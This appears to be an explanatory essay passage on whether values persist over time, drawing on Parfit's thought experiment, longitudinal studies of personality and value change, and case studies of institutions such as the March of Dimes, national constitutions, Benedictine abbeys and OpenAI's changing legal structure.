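In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit suggested that different views of personal identity support different moral claims. *Reasons and Persons* later applied this idea to a change of values. In his example, a young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me," and asks her to think that he has ceased to exist if he loses them. In middle age he loses them and asks her to let him revoke the document.

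Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, even from a promise to ignore later requests. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders an attack and tells his troops to disregard any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The exception is when something clouds a person's judgement, so a friend who promised to withhold cigarettes may refuse a smoker who begs for one. But if the husband is thinking clearly, his wife can consider herself still bound only if the man now asking is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to. Parfit thinks she can plausibly believe this. She loved and married the young idealist, and she regards the cynical landowner as his "later self".

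This way of speaking has moral consequences. Parfit argues that weaker psychological connections reduce what someone deserves, so a 90-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner may no longer deserve punishment for injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at 20. He acknowledges that the idea could be abused, since a bank robber could blame this morning's robbery on a past self. He replies that others would see through this, and that people do not simply choose their sincere beliefs about when a new self has begun.

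The case does not show that the husband is numerically a different man, and Parfit does not say that he is. The plan depends on his being the same man, because the document gives away land that the older man will inherit. If he were somebody else, the young man would have signed away another person's property. Parfit notices a related problem, that someone who makes a promise on behalf of "all of my later selves" may be able to bind only the present one.

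On Korsgaard's account, much depends on how the husband lost his ideals. If he came to think, after long reflection, that dividing the estates would leave the peasants hungry, he changed his own mind and is still the person his wife made her promise to. If comfort and flattery wore his ideals away without him deciding anything, he has a weaker claim to be that person. Korsgaard admits that it can be hard to tell a change someone makes from one that happens to them, for instance after a tragedy.

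By the young man's own test, he exists only as long as his ideals do. If this were true of everyone, people's essential values would be perfectly stable, but only because anyone who gave them up would count as a new person. If a man gives up socialism at 45, his socialism lasted equally long whether one says that he changed his values or that a new self replaced him.

### Persons without their values, and values without their persons

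Denying a deep self therefore does not show that character or values must change. How long values last depends on things like habit, memory, friends or an effort to live up to them, all of which could exist without a soul. A person who was only a bundle of perceptions might keep his faith until he died. Having a deep self would not prevent change either, since someone with an indestructible soul might still lose his faith at 40.

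Most accounts of persistence also allow a person to outlast a complete change of values, although they set different conditions.

| What makes someone the same person | Does the person survive a complete change of values? |
|---|---|
| Memory | Yes, if the later person remembers the earlier one's experiences |
| Psychological continuity | Yes, if a chain of connections joins the old values to the new |
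| Being the same organism | Yes, for as long as the organism lives |
| A unified life story | Yes, if the change makes sense as part of the story |
| Unity as an agent | Yes, if the person brought the change about |

Hume and Olson most clearly answer yes. The young Russian answers no, at least about himself. Parfit is in between, because he accepts that the husband and the young man are the same person but denies that this settles what the wife owes each of them.

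Values can also persist across different persons. If surgeons divide a patient who loves music into two people, Lefty and Righty, both will love music, even if neither of them is the patient. An everyday example is an institution that keeps its values after all its members have been replaced. Lefty's love of music is a new love that resembles the patient's, but Lefty cares about the same thing as much as the patient did, and that is usually all people mean when they say a value has lasted.

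Some values do not transfer so easily, because they are about the person who holds them. A mother may want to raise her son herself. A copy of her would also think "I want to raise him", but "I" would mean the copy, and the mother might be horrified if the copy got its wish. The Russian's socialism is different, because he wants the peasants to get the land, whoever gives it to them. If his wife shares his ideals and keeps them, she will serve them better than the man he will become.

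## How much do people's values change over a lifetime?

Under most theories of personal identity, someone can change their values and still be the same person. Psychologists and sociologists study how often such change happens by asking the same people the same questions about personality, values and opinions over years and sometimes decades. This is called a panel study, and each round of questions is a wave. Whether people look stable in these studies depends partly on which kind of change one counts.

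### Rank order and averages

Suppose five people take a test of conscientiousness at 20 and again at 50. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| Person | Score at 20 | Score at 50 if everyone gains 2 points | Score at 50 if the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Chloe | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Ella | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| *Average* | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| *Correlation with score at 20* | | 1 | −1 |

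In the first outcome everyone's score has changed, but Ella still scores highest and Ana lowest, and rank-order stability, the correlation between scores at the two dates, is perfect. In the second outcome Ana and Ella have swapped places, but the average is the same, so someone who looked only at averages would miss the change. Supporting a claim that people stay close to where they started therefore requires both the average and the correlation.

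Questionnaire answers also contain random error, because people misread a question, tick the wrong box or answer in a bad mood. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from this error. If reliability is the same at both dates and the errors are unrelated, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the reliability. With a reliability of 0.7, people who had not changed at all would show a correlation of 0.7, and a true correlation of 0.9 would come out as 0.63. Random error makes individuals look more changeable than they are, although it mostly cancels out in the average of a large group.

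### Personality

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 3,217 correlations from 152 longitudinal studies. Over 6.7 years, the correlation between people's earlier and later trait scores was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. A later meta-analysis by Bleidorn and colleagues, *Personality stability and change*, drew on newer studies with 178,503 participants. It confirmed the rise in early life but found little sign of a further rise after 25.

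Even a correlation of 0.74 leaves room for individuals to change. If scores are equally spread out at both dates, the standard deviation of people's changes (a measure of how far they typically lie from the average change) is √(2(1 − r)) times the standard deviation of the scores, where r is the correlation. For r = 0.74 the ratio is 0.72, though some of that apparent change is measurement error.

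The correlation falls as the interval gets longer, but *Development of narcissism across the life span*, a meta-analysis covering ages 8 to 77, found that it eventually levels off. Over an average of 11.42 years, the correlations were 0.73 for the admiration-seeking form of narcissism, 0.68 for the antagonistic form and 0.60 for the neurotic form. Over very long intervals, they approached 0.62, 0.52 and 0.33. If shifts in values accumulated, with every year bringing new, permanent changes unrelated to the old ones, the correlation would eventually approach zero. Something appears to hold part of a person's relative position in place, though we can't tell from these figures whether it is genes, habits or circumstances.

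One much-shared result seems to contradict this, but it is a poor guide to how much a 40-year-old will change by 60. The World Economic Forum's *Our personalities change beyond recognition from 14 to 77* (2017) reports on what it calls the longest personality study of all time. Traits have not yet settled at 14, and 63 years is an extremely long interval. Both lower the correlation between the two ages.

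Average levels of personality traits also change with age. Roberts and two co-authors found in *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006) that people become more conscientious and emotionally stable, especially between 20 and 40. The largest recent study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), combined eight panels from four countries with 166,971 participants. No participant was followed from age 15 to 90, so the researchers estimated the average change across those ages from people followed over different, overlapping age ranges. According to Silicon Canals, an online magazine, extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations across those ages, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22.

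Wright and colleagues also added up the yearly changes regardless of direction. For conscientiousness, the total was 1.91 standard deviations, about four times the net change. The average person's conscientiousness rose at some ages and fell at others, so the changes partly cancelled out and left a 90-year-old less than half a standard deviation from where they began.

### Basic values

Values are what people care about, and they differ somewhat from personality traits, which describe how people tend to behave. The most widely used framework for values, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare and for nature). Some of these conflict. People who care greatly about novelty tend to care less about security, and people who care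 greatly about power tend to care less about the welfare of others.

In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) measured nine of these values seven times between 2008 and 2020 in 1,599 Dutch people, who were 16 to 84 at the start. The average rank-order correlation was 0.53 from one wave to the next and still 0.44 over the full twelve years. If each wave's changes had been permanent and the measurements perfect, the twelve-year correlation would have been about 0.02 (0.53 to the sixth power).

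The correlation between people's values in 2008 and 2009 was also 0.53. Values probably change little in a single year, so most of the shortfall from 1 must be measurement error or passing mood. On that assumption, dividing the observed twelve-year correlation of 0.44 by 0.53 gives a true correlation of roughly 0.83. If values did change appreciably between 2008 and 2009, the true figure is lower.

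Leijen and colleagues also examined whether each person ranked their values in the same order in 2008 and 2020. The median correlation between a person's two rankings was 0.70, but it varied widely. For a quarter of participants it was below 0.47, and for at least one it was −0.97, an almost complete reversal. The average of 0.61 across all participants is therefore compatible with drastic changes in a few people's values.

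Millennials, the youngest generation in the study, changed most. Their average twelve-year correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.47 for baby boomers. They came to care less about power and stimulation and more about security and self-direction. Average values in the oldest generation did not change.

Other panels also show change after adolescence, but in them it ends later or not at all. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed German peace activists for 18 years and a representative German sample for 26, and found that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than before. In 11 years of data on 10,860 Dutch adults aged 25 to 70, Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that values continued to change into late adulthood.

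The choice of questionnaire may matter as much as age. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, by Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, reports correlations of 0.69 and then 0.77 for 270 people in their twenties, tested three times at four-year intervals. These are much higher than the Dutch figures, even though values are supposed to be least settled at that age.

None of these instruments separates final values from instrumental ones, which weakens them as tests of the impossibility argument. A man who rates power lower than before may have changed only his view of what his family needs.

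### Do people change their minds for good?

Sociologists have found a way to tell lasting changes of opinion from temporary ones. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two simple models of how someone answers the same question year after year. In the *active updating* model, each answer starts from the previous one and adds whatever has happened since:

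y(t) = y(t − 1) + shock

In the *settled dispositions* model, a person has a fixed baseline U, and events push the answer away from it only briefly:

y(t) = U + shock

Three waves are enough to distinguish them. Suppose a woman supports a policy in 2008 and opposes it in 2010. If she has changed her mind for good, her 2010 answer is the better guide to what she will think in 2012. If she has a settled opinion and one of the two answers was a slip, both are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted the third answer from the first two:

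expected y(3) = α + φβ·y(2) + (1 − φ)β·y(1)

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable people's answers are overall. The important number is φ, the weight on the more recent answer. It equals 0.5 if everyone has a settled disposition and moves towards 1 as people make lasting changes.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The data came from panels of people who were each interviewed three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. Answers to about 40% of the questions showed no sign of updating. For most of the rest, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

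One of the questions was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer in the second wave than in the first. If all 257 had settled views, about half of them (129) should have kept the new answer in the third wave. 147 did, which is 18 more than expected, or less than 1% of the sample. This slightly undercounts lasting change. If people whose views changed for good always keep their new answer, and half of the others keep it by chance, about 37 people must have changed for good, which is still under 2% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey estimate that lasting change was below 1% for most questions and never above 5%.

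All six questions about gay rights were exceptions, showing lasting change while political leaders were publicly changing their positions. Changes in behaviour that other people or physical objects help maintain, such as going to church or owning a gun, also lasted better than changes in private opinion. For some questions, including political ideology and whether most people can be trusted, all the evidence of lasting change came from people aged 30 or under.

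The method cannot detect a shift that everybody makes by the same amount in the same direction, because the constant α absorbs it and φ does not change. The impossibility argument predicts exactly this kind of slow, common drift. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, partly filled this gap. They analysed each question separately in each panel, 536 combinations in all. The settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%. A stricter model, in which neither individuals nor the average changed, still fitted 83% acceptably.

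However, change that is too slow to detect over four years may be obvious over thirty. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used panels lasting between 3 and 36 years and tested a model in which each person's answers could move steadily up or down at their own rate. This model fit best for 297 of 428 questions, and the settled model for 112. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that these two seemingly contradictory sets of results address whether people change but neglect how much. People in Lersch's data moved by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which would add up to 0.42 over sixty years even if they kept moving in the same direction. Edelmann and colleagues examined 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and likewise found that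 change is common but usually small.

### Upheaval

Ordinary life in a rich country may be too easy a test of whether values are stable. Schwartz lists war, famine, economic crisis and pandemics among the things that could change adults' values, along with physical decline and life events such as marriage and retirement. Researchers have compared people's values before and after an earthquake, a terrorist attack and emigration. But Leijen and colleagues classify these as studies that measured values twice, and two measurements cannot show whether a shift lasted. If an emigrant cares more about security six months after arriving than before leaving, researchers would need a third measurement, perhaps once the emigrant has a home and a job, to tell whether this was a new value or a reaction to a hard year. Researchers therefore know much less about how long such shifts last than about how stable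 values are in calmer times.

The large panels happened to cover some upheavals. Leijen and colleagues' last wave was in 2020, the year COVID-19 spread worldwide. The average correlation between 2017 and 2020 was 0.525, the same as between 2014 and 2017. If the pandemic had begun to affect people's values by the time they answered, it had not noticeably changed how they ranked relative to one another. However, a correlation cannot rule out a change that everyone shared, such as greater concern with security.

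The American panels covered the financial crisis of 2008 and the recession that followed. People's confidence in banks and their belief that they could find a good job showed some of the most lasting change. Confidence in the executive branch also changed durably, but only in the panel in which a new president took office between the first two waves, where φ reached 0.95. In all these cases, what people were judging had changed, so their final values may have stayed the same.

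The shift in people's views on gay rights during rapid social change is a better candidate for a change in values, and it lasted. But it too may have been a refinement that their earlier selves would accept, if people who had always believed in equal treatment came to see that it applied to gay couples.

The same event can also affect people differently. *How people interpret life milestones is tied to how their personalities develop* (Setionago, 2026) reports a study in which the effects of major life events on personality depended on people's age and gender, how they interpreted the event, and who did the rating.

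### Do people see it coming?

The young Russian in Parfit's example expects his ideals to fade and takes precautions. If *The end of history illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) is right, he is unusual. The study surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past decade, and others predicted how much they would change in the next. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future.

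Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the method relies on people's memories of what they used to be like. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their modest forecasts could be correct. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found what he called a subtle but bad mistake in the analysis, and the blog Psychological Statistics described his criticisms as valid.

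Forecasts of this kind are easy to misread. A man with a score of 5 might be sure that in ten years it will be either 4 or 6, with equal chances. If asked for his most accurate prediction, he should answer 5, the midpoint. Subtracting his present score then gives a predicted change of zero, even though he expects to change by a point.

A better test compares predictions with what later happens. Harris and Busseri did this in 2019 with data from American adults surveyed three times at nine-year intervals. In the second survey, participants rated their life satisfaction ten years earlier and predicted it for ten years later. The first and third surveys showed approximately how satisfied they were at those times. Quoidbach and colleagues objected that the analysis concentrated on averages and neglected individual differences. Harris and Busseri replied in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history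 illusion'* (2020), which reports that most people were accurate or expected *too much* change. Life satisfaction is not a value, though, so people might still misjudge how much their values will change.

People seem to underestimate how much personality changes in the general population. Wright and colleagues asked 887 American adults how much 25 characteristics change in the population between ages 15 and 90. Participants rated the five main personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else on the list, but in the panel data those traits changed as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more. This is a reason to doubt that sincerely feeling settled is good evidence of being settled, although the study does not show that anyone is wrong about themselves, since it asked about people in general.

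### Which changes make someone seem a different person?

A man can become less outgoing without his wife feeling that she has lost him. To find out which changes do make people feel they have lost someone, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives and friends of people with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia (76 patients) often damages empathy, honesty and self-restraint. Alzheimer's disease (114) typically affects memory first. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (58), included as a comparison, mainly affects movement. About three quarters of the participants described a spouse or partner.

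They rated how much the patient had changed on 15 traits closely tied to morality, such as honesty and compassion, and on 15 others, such as curiosity and humour. They also answered four questions about identity on a scale from 1 to 5, including whether the patient still seemed the same person underneath. The average answer was 4.22 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases interfered with daily life about equally.

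Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each kind of change separately contributed to perceived loss of identity. Moral change contributed most, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73, meaning that one standard deviation more moral change went with 0.73 standard deviations more perceived loss of identity. Trouble with language had a coefficient of 0.15. Memory loss and changes in non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

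This finding is a problem for the view that memory is what makes people the same in the eyes of those who love them. It is not evidence about numerical identity, which concerns whether someone is literally one and the same person over time. For each patient, one person rated both the moral change and the loss of identity, on a single occasion, looking back over an illness that had lasted eight years on average. A daughter who feels that her father is no longer the same person might therefore judge him less kind than he is.

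If the result also holds for healthy people, whether someone's character stays recognisable depends mostly on how stable their moral values are. Moral values are no less stable than other values. In the Dutch panel, the twelve-year correlations for benevolence and universalism were 0.45 and 0.47, slightly above the average for all nine values.

### What the panels mean for the impossibility argument

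Some evidence supports the premise that nothing protects values from being changed by learning. Adults' values change, Americans' views on gay rights shifted durably within a few years, and researchers have found no age after which values reliably stop changing.

The evidence gives less support to the next step, that adapting regularly shifts an agent's values. Over two-year periods, American adults took new jobs, moved house, had children and lived through a recession, yet on most questions hardly any of them changed their opinions permanently. People evidently adapt a great deal without much change in what they report caring about.

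Most of the change that surveys record does not accumulate, because it reverses within a few years or was only measurement error. The premise that shifts accumulate because nothing brings values back is partly right about the slower changes that remain. Extraversion, for example, declines across a lifetime and does not recover. But it declines by only three quarters of a standard deviation in 75 years, and at 90 the average person is still within one standard deviation of their starting point on all five personality traits. Individuals can change far more than that, as the Dutch participant with the inverted ranking did.

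Even these figures probably overstate value drift, because it includes only changes that the earlier person would not have approved of. None of the panels measured what 20-year-olds would think of the values they later came to hold. Many would presumably be pleased to become more conscientious and less anxious, but they might be less pleased to lose their taste for adventure.

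## Do institutions keep their purposes?

The panel studies followed the same people for years, but an institution that lasts long enough replaces everyone in it. It can keep a purpose only if newcomers adopt it. However, unlike most individuals, an institution can write its purpose down, make rules to protect it and appoint people to enforce them.

An institution can keep or lose four things separately: its name and legal existence, its rules, its stated purpose, and what it actually does. For example, according to *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), Chile became a democracy but kept, with significant amendments, the constitution that General Pinochet's dictatorship introduced in 1980. Afghanistan made minor changes to its constitution in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. Whether an institution's name has changed is therefore weak evidence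 of whether its purpose has.

### When the organisation becomes the point

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that a few leaders end up controlling any large organisation. He focused on socialist parties, above all Germany's Social Democrats, because their commitment to democracy should have made them the least likely to fit the law. Thousands of members cannot jointly negotiate or edit a newspaper, so they hand such work to paid officials. The officials gain expertise and control over information, and most members are too busy or too grateful to challenge them. A former factory worker who now earns a living as a party secretary has a lot to lose if the police close the party. Michels thought such leaders become cautious and start to treat the party, originally a means to revolution, as an end in itself.

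Sociologists call this last step goal displacement. An organisation comes to serve another end, often its own survival, instead of its founding purpose.

A few leaders can run an organisation and still serve its original purpose, so oligarchy does not imply displacement. Nor is oligarchy inevitable. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Trow and Coleman described an American printers' union in which two organised parties regularly competed for office and replaced each other. This one case is enough to refute Michels's claim that oligarchy is an iron law, although he may still have been right about what usually happens.

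### What the March of Dimes did after polio

An organisation can also lose its purpose by achieving it. In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later the March of Dimes, to fight polio. The sociologist David Sills studied its volunteers in a 1957 book, two years after researchers showed that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes how the foundation faced the question of what would happen to the volunteers' devotion once they had done their job. Sills used the term "succession of goals" for when an organisation reaches its goal and takes up a new one.

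*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how the leaders chose the new goal. In 1951, when Salk began work on the vaccine, the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car would soon be obsolete. He put a colleague, Melvin Glasser, "in charge of worrying". The foundation commissioned surveys of the public and of its own volunteers, and Glasser drew up 28 criteria for a new programme. One was that the health problem should threaten people of every region and class, because the foundation depended on small gifts from tens of millions of Americans.

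The leaders considered old age and mental illness, which they recognised as serious public health problems. They turned old age down partly because they didn't expect it to interest the local chapters. They worried that volunteers could do little to help with mental illness, and that shame and fear would put off donors. In 1958 they settled on arthritis and birth defects, along with research on viruses and disorders of the nervous system.

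This looks like goal displacement, because the leaders kept the organisation and chose a purpose to suit it. O'Connor said that closing it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people". But he argued that its scientific expertise and volunteers could do more good, which is a reason to keep the organisation as a means of doing good. Whether its purpose changed depends on how broadly one describes it. The foundation gave up fighting polio as its main aim, but it went on protecting children from disabling conditions. Hanson raised the same difficulty about the love of a song.

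Many supporters evidently cared about the narrower purpose. Donations fell for ten years and did not regain their 1954 level of $64 million until the 1980s. By 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent. When O'Connor stopped paying for polio patients' care in 1960 and headquarters began to merge chapters, more volunteers left than expected. In 1964 the foundation handed its arthritis work to another charity and concentrated on birth defects. Donations rose in 1965 for the first time in a decade. The organisation and a version of its purpose had survived, but much of the original membership had left.

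### How long do constitutions last?

One charity cannot show what usually happens, and a collection of famous old institutions would be worse evidence because it leaves out the ones that failed, a mistake called survivorship bias. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever adopted have reached the age of 100. Someone who looked only at the longest-lived, headed by those of the United States (1789) and Norway (1814), might conclude that constitutions last for centuries.

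Elkins and colleagues avoided this bias by counting all 792 constitutions that independent states, except the United Kingdom, adopted between 1789 and 2006. By the end of that period, states had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and the other 192 were still in force. Leaving out those 192 would have removed many of the most durable constitutions, and treating 2006 as their final year would have understated how long they last. The study therefore used survival analysis, which treats a constitution that began in 1990 and was still in force in 2006 as having lasted at least 16 years.

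The average lifespan of a constitution was 17 years. Half end within 18 years, about 7% last less than two, and 19% last at least 50. Averages range from about 10 years in Africa to 32 in Western Europe. The average has also fallen, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since.

The study also found that constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's amendment procedure to estimate how likely amendment would be in otherwise average conditions. They did not measure ease of amendment by counting past amendments, because the same crises can lead to both amendment and replacement. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

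Their explanation is that a president who wants a forbidden extra term will amend the constitution if that is easy and may replace it if it isn't. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run again. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments past their legislatures, so each oversaw the writing of a new constitution. The study is observational, so some unmeasured feature of countries with flexible constitutions may account for part of the difference. The United States is also a clear exception, because its constitution is old and extremely hard to amend.

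If the explanation is right, adapting helped these constitutions survive. It also changed them, but usually not by much. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 attributes and found a correlation of 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year in which it was amended, compared with 0.53 between a constitution and its replacement. If each year of amendments altered the text independently, it would take about 31 such years to change it as much as one replacement does. But some attributes matter more than others. A president who removes a term limit changes very little of the text, but people who wrote the constitution to prevent one-man rule might feel that the president had destroyed its purpose.

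### A thousand years of Benedictines

Benedictine abbeys have lasted much longer. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers all 133 that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. Their average lifetime up to 2008 was 604 years. The researchers then ignored the years before 1000, when Benedictine monasticism was not yet distinct, left out temporary closures, and counted an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two. This gave 150 abbeys with an average life of 463 years.

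| What happened to the abbey | Share |
|---|---|
| Still open | 17% |
| Closed by outside forces, such as the Reformation, secularisation or plague | 53% |
| Closed voluntarily | 4% |
| Closed after mismanagement, such as indiscipline or insolvency | 13% |
| Closed after a failure of control, such as a hostile takeover | 7% |
| Became a collegiate church | 6% |

The last three rows cover about 40 abbeys that failed for internal reasons. The collegiate churches are the most obvious cases of a lost purpose, because their members could own private property, and Rost and colleagues think the wish for wealth usually explains the change.

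The 26% understates how often abbeys would have failed if left alone, because the Reformation and secularisation closed many that might have failed later. A rate per year is fairer. The 150 abbeys existed for a total of about 69,000 years, with about one internal failure per 1,700 years of abbey life. At that rate, an abbey would have roughly a three-in-four chance of going 500 years without an internal failure.

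Rost and colleagues also found that abbeys with internal failures lasted between 313 and 387 years on average, compared with 568 years for those closed by outside forces. Part of this gap reflects timing, because abbeys still open when governments secularised monasteries in the early nineteenth century were usually already old.

Some survivorship bias may also remain. The study includes every abbey, but not small communities that collapsed before becoming independent abbeys. The Benedictines are one of the most successful orders, and a sample of all religious communities ever founded would probably look much less stable.

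Abbeys also strayed from their purpose without closing. Some abbots and even whole monasteries lived in luxury, and the rules on private property varied from strict to lax. But Rost and colleagues report that the Benedictines always returned to the rule of St Benedict, a book of precepts for monks living together. Over centuries, they were stable more in the sense of recovering from disturbances than of staying within a narrow range.

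Members of the order from outside a Benedictine abbey visit it periodically to inspect how it is run. *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* (Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues, 2014) describes these "visitations" as an important way of countering aberrations. Abbeys also choose new members carefully. A candidate lives in the monastery for a few months, spends a year on probation and takes temporary vows for three years, and the other monks must agree before he becomes a full member. *The corporate governance of Benedictine abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2010) mentions groupthink and the danger of dictatorship as drawbacks of these methods. A community that admits only people who share its values may also find it harder to notice when those values are mistaken.

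### OpenAI since 2015

Monasteries had centuries to correct themselves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has changed its legal form twice in about a decade, and each time it described its purpose in its own documents.

| Year | Legal form | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Non-profit | Advance digital intelligence so as to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
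| 2018 | Non-profit | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |
| 2019 | Non-profit controlling a company with capped returns for investors | As in 2018 |
| 2025 | Non-profit foundation controlling a company with ordinary shares | As in 2018 |

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that freedom from financial obligations would let it "better focus on a positive human impact". OpenAI (2019) later explained that it needed billions of dollars for computing power, and created a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. It said its mission came first and it might update the structure as the world changed. In 2025 it removed the caps. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation then held 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%, but only the foundation appoints the company's directors. As a public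 benefit corporation, the company must pursue its stated mission and consider the interests of people other than shareholders. In 2026 it filed preliminary paperwork that could lead to a stock market listing, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026).

*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), by OpenAI's chair, says that OpenAI "remains a nonprofit dedicated to that same mission". On this view, only the means have changed. The 2015 announcement partly supports this, because it presented freedom from financial pressure as a way to benefit people, not as valuable in itself. But it also gave a reason to expect that financial pressure would make the mission harder to follow.

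The wording of a mission statement alone cannot settle whether an institution has kept its purpose, because the wording can stay the same after the practice changes, or change while the practice continues. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 to 2024. The phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" stayed in the returns through the one for 2023, years after OpenAI had taken on investors. The return for 2024 cut the statement to one sentence, without that phrase or any mention of safety. But the new sentence closely follows the 2018 charter, and the same return (OpenAI, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*) still refers elsewhere to AI that "safely benefits humanity".

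The stated purpose is also very broad. Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity. A company could change almost anything it does and still keep to that goal on paper.

The decisions OpenAI's directors make when the mission conflicts with profit would be better evidence. The restructuring's most important condition, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over it, is that directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Michels would have shared this concern, because people who owe duties to investors as well as to the mission may come to treat the company's success as the goal.

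### Can rules protect a purpose?

The founders of an institution can try to keep later members from changing its purpose, which lawyers call entrenchment. They usually do this by requiring more than a simple majority for any change. An amendment to the US Constitution, for example, normally needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states.

Two thirds of each federal chamber can amend most of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, and they have done so more than 60 times. But Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that would affect the country's division into states or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The protected principles have lasted for more than 75 years while much of the rest has changed. This is what we would expect if the institution had bounded stability, but it's unclear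 how much Article 79(3) contributed, since no large majority has tried to abolish democracy in that time.

Article 79(3) does not list itself among the provisions it protects, so a government might first repeal it and then amend Article 1. Most German constitutional lawyers argue that it implicitly protects itself, since it would otherwise be pointless. Article 146 also allows the Basic Law to be replaced by a constitution that the German people freely adopt.

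The loophole raises a more general puzzle, whether a rule can authorise its own amendment. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross discussed it in 1969, using Article 88 of Denmark's constitution, which sets out how to amend the constitution. Simplified, his argument runs:

1. Article 88 says that the constitution can change only by procedure P.
2. Using procedure P, the Danes replace Article 88 with an article that says the constitution can change only by procedure Q.
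3. So the constitution can change only by procedure Q.

The conclusion contradicts the first line, yet is supposed to get its authority from it. Ross concluded that Article 88 cannot be the highest rule in the system. He proposed an unchanging, unwritten rule above it, requiring people to obey the authority that Article 88 sets up until that authority names a successor, and then to obey the successor.

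The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had answered an earlier version of the argument that the two procedures apply at different times. P is valid until the amendment takes effect and Q is valid afterwards, which is no more contradictory than a shop changing its opening hours. Peter Suber, in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), argued that legal systems do amend their amendment rules, and that the new rule is valid because people and officials accept it, whether or not it can be logically derived from the old one.

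Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which players take turns changing the rules. Some rules start out "immutable", but the players can make an immutable rule mutable by a unanimous vote and then amend it like any other. If Suber is right about law, unamendable clauses have a similar weakness. They can slow a change, and they give its opponents something definite to rally around, but they stop working if nearly everyone stops accepting them.

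Entrenchment can even shorten the life of what it protects. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade any amendment before 1838, and Bolivia adopted a new constitution in 1831. Under very strict rules, later members also have to handle new situations by reinterpreting the old text.

### Stable members, unstable group

An institution's decisions can keep changing even if none of its members ever change their values. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered why in the eighteenth century. Suppose a charity has three trustees, who rank its possible purposes as follows.

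| Trustee | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Care | Research | Education |
| Bo | Research | Education | Care |
| Cy | Education | Care | Research |

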